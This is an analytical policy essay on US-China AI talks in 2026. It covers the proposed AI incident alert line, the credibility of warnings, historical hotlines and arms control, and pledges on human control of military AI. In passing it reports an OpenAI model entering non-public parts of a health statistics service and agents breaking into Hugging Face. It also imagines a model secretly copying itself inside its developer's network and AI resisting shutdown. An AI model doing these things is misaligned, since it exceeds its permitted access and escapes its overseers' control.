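Talks resumed after a new American model alarmed both governments. Anthropic released Mythos in April 2026, and *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the model showed an unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks. Trump and Xi agreed to a new round of talks when they met in Beijing in May. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the aim was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals.

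Chinese experts had asked for talks before then. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called at Davos in January for the official dialogue to resume, and Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at Munich in February. They may have helped prepare Beijing for the idea, but Mythos would have given both presidents a reason to talk even without their appeals.

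Bessent proposed the incident line on 20 September, when he met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York during wider talks on trade. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the two sides left chip controls out of the discussion. Relations were poor. Twelve days earlier, three American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of copying American models by distillation, which China denied.

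Kelly and colleagues found no formal AI agreement when the Washington summit ended on 25 September, but the White House published its list of outcomes late that night. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the list included a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The Chinese government confirmed both the next day. The summit therefore produced an agreement on how the governments would talk about AI, but no limits on what either could build.

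The two governments used different names for the subject. The White House said both had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. But in the Chinese text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), Beijing announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". The difference is small, but governments that want common knowledge of what they have agreed usually begin by using the same words.

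Experts had proposed something similar. In 2025, RAND had recommended that Americans discuss incident reporting with China. Before the September talks, Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* suggested a standing body modelled on the two armed forces' regular talks about safety at sea. Elmgren had also co-written the study of CnAISDA. But Xi had apparently wanted an emergency line in 2023, and anyone who knew of the Cold War hotline could have thought of one for AI.

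Bessent did not credit any expert with the idea. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) quotes him as saying that Washington wanted more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world". The July break-in at Hugging Face had given both governments a strong reason to act. If OpenAI's agents had entered a Chinese government network instead, officials in Beijing might have mistaken the intrusion for an American attack. The Cuban missile crisis had likewise given Washington and Moscow a strong reason to set up the first hotline. In both cases, the event explains the timing much better than the experts' influence does.

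### What a warning would be worth

By the middle of November the governments had said little about how the line would work. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it, which incidents the two sides should report, or what either should do after a warning. The same article reports that in June an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients. If the service had been Chinese, officials without an agreed threshold might have disagreed about whether the intrusion was serious enough to report.

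Earlier communication lines between the two countries have often failed. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. During the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023, the American defense secretary tried the military line, but the Chinese side did not connect the call. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* adds that calls on the military line require 48 hours' notice and that the people who answer existing lines lack the expertise to judge an AI incident. Faster equipment and better staff would solve those two problems but would not help if a government chose not to answer.

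A warning also has to be believable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese AI agents break into an American power company, and that American officials initially put the chance of an accident at 20 percent. Suppose also that Beijing would report 90 percent of real accidents but would pass off 30 percent of deliberate attacks as accidents. A warning from Beijing should then raise the Americans' estimate to 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.24), or about 43 percent, so they should still think an attack more likely. If engineers from both countries could examine the agents' records well enough that Beijing could pass off only 5 percent of attacks as accidents, the same warning should raise the estimate to about 82 percent.

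Silence would become more dangerous. In the first case, if no warning came, the chance of an accident would fall from 20 percent to about 3 percent. But Beijing might be silent because the company responsible had not noticed the break-in or had not told anyone. The line therefore depends on what companies report to their own governments. Manoj Harjani, a Singapore researcher whom Lim and Kok interviewed, saw the lack of a role for companies as a key gap.

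Researchers could do more here than they did in getting the line agreed, by helping officials decide which events deserve a warning and what evidence should go with it. Sun Chenghao of the Tsinghua centre told Lim and Kok that the two sides need agreed contacts, categories of incident and emergency procedures. He thought they could start from shared vulnerabilities without first trusting each other. George Chen, an adviser at a Washington consulting firm, told them substance would come only after trust. The calculation suggests both are partly right, since a warning is useful without trust but much more useful if the other side can check it.

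### Whether AI can be limited like missiles

People who hope for more than a telephone line can point to changes on the Chinese side. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued in May that recognition of the most extreme AI risks "is no longer one-sided". It noted that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had found the Shanghai AI Laboratory's test results similar to his company's. It wanted the governments to begin by discussing how to test models. Hass, who has watched both kinds of talks, thinks progress comes in jumps after meetings that seem to achieve nothing.

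Some former American officials support talks for a more self-interested reason. Jeannette Chu, who once handled export controls at the American embassy in Beijing, told an audience in July that dialogue was a matter of "self-preservation", because it let Americans see how China was developing AI and where it was having trouble. As Chow quotes her, she also mentioned exploiting Chinese vulnerabilities. This is a sensible argument to make to a sceptical Congress, but it would also give Chinese participants a good reason to say as little as possible.

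People who have negotiated with China are less optimistic about official talks. For *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, a former American diplomat, asked two groups to rate twelve possible topics for an official dialogue. The first group was seven former American officials who had taken part in official talks with China, and the second was six people involved in Track II dialogues or AI safety. Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress, nuclear risk and the use of new models to repair weaknesses in open-source software. The second group was more optimistic about almost every topic.

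The poll is very small, and most of its participants came from Kimmel's own contacts. If one of seven people moved from 2 to 4 on the five-point scale, the average would rise by almost 0.3. Still, one would expect such a gap if Track II participants mainly hear what their counterparts think, while officials mainly hear what their counterparts have been instructed to say. The topics that scored highest on value and feasibility together were chemical, biological and nuclear threats, biosecurity controls on models, non-state actors, and nuclear risk, and loss of control was not among them.

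Kimmel's explanation resembles one given for Soviet policy in the 1960s. China is building up its nuclear force and will not negotiate limits while it is behind, and Kimmel expects the same in AI. But Soviet leaders did accept limits on missile defences, where they also trailed and had less hope of catching up. If Chinese leaders think the same way, their view of a limit on AI will depend on whether they expect to catch up. Chip restrictions might then make them more willing to accept a limit, but only if they came to believe the restrictions would work permanently.

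The National Institute for Public Policy, an American research organisation, raises the more basic objection that governments cannot count and cap AI as they did weapons. Satellites could photograph the launchers that the ABM Treaty limited, but an AI model is a file that its owner can copy in minutes. The same model can write a school essay or attack a network, and a small model may be more dangerous than a larger one. Companies also own most of the strongest models, whereas the superpowers owned all of the missiles.

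This is a strong argument against a treaty that caps the number of models, but a weaker one against limits on the largest training runs, because inspectors can count chips. It does not apply to agreements that don't involve counting. In 1971, a year before the ABM Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and so risk war. Schelling's definition of arms control easily covers such an agreement. The AI incident line is a similar arrangement, except that in 1971 the superpowers wrote down what they would report.

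MacCarthy and Schonander recommend even more modest AI talks, limited to exchanging technical practices on subjects such as cyberattacks and unreliable systems, without negotiated commitments. This would avoid the problem of counting and most of the disputes over chips. It would also leave each government free to ignore what its experts agree, as Track II already does.

### Fear of incidents and fear of losing control

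Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Bessent told a television interviewer that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should start without a person involved. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he also said this had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi in more general terms, asking both countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control.

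The Shenzhen pledge extends the Lima pledge to other weapons and has the same limitation. An army can follow it because it worries about accidents, or because its generals want to keep their authority, without believing that an AI system might one day resist being switched off.

Except in the Bletchley Declaration, Washington and Beijing seem never to have treated runaway AI as a real danger at the same time. In Geneva in 2024, the Americans raised the risk and the Chinese dismissed it. By autumn 2026, Xi was calling for human control of AI, while the American president was calling fears of runaway AI a hoax. Kimmel warns that when Chinese officials speak of "secure and controllable" AI, they may mean protecting Chinese technology from foreigners.

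The incident line does not require Xi and Trump to agree about any of this. Xi could want it because he fears that AI will escape human control, and Trump because he fears that terrorists will use AI or that Beijing will mistake an accident for an attack. Both would still gain from a prompt warning. So far, the official record shows a shared interest in avoiding incidents and misunderstandings, but only slight evidence of a shared theory about loss of control.

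Experts are still trying to supply that theory. In 2026 specialists from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, spoke at forums in Shanghai and Beijing. As IST's *Ahead of Beijing* describes, they presented a method for spotting early signs of loss of control, adapted from how intelligence agencies watch for coming crises.

If the governments write a list of reportable incidents, it would show whether the researchers' ideas had reached officials. Any list would include break-ins and power cuts, because they do obvious harm. A model that secretly copied itself inside its developer's own network might harm nobody at first, so a government would want to hear about it only if it expected something worse to follow. The presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.
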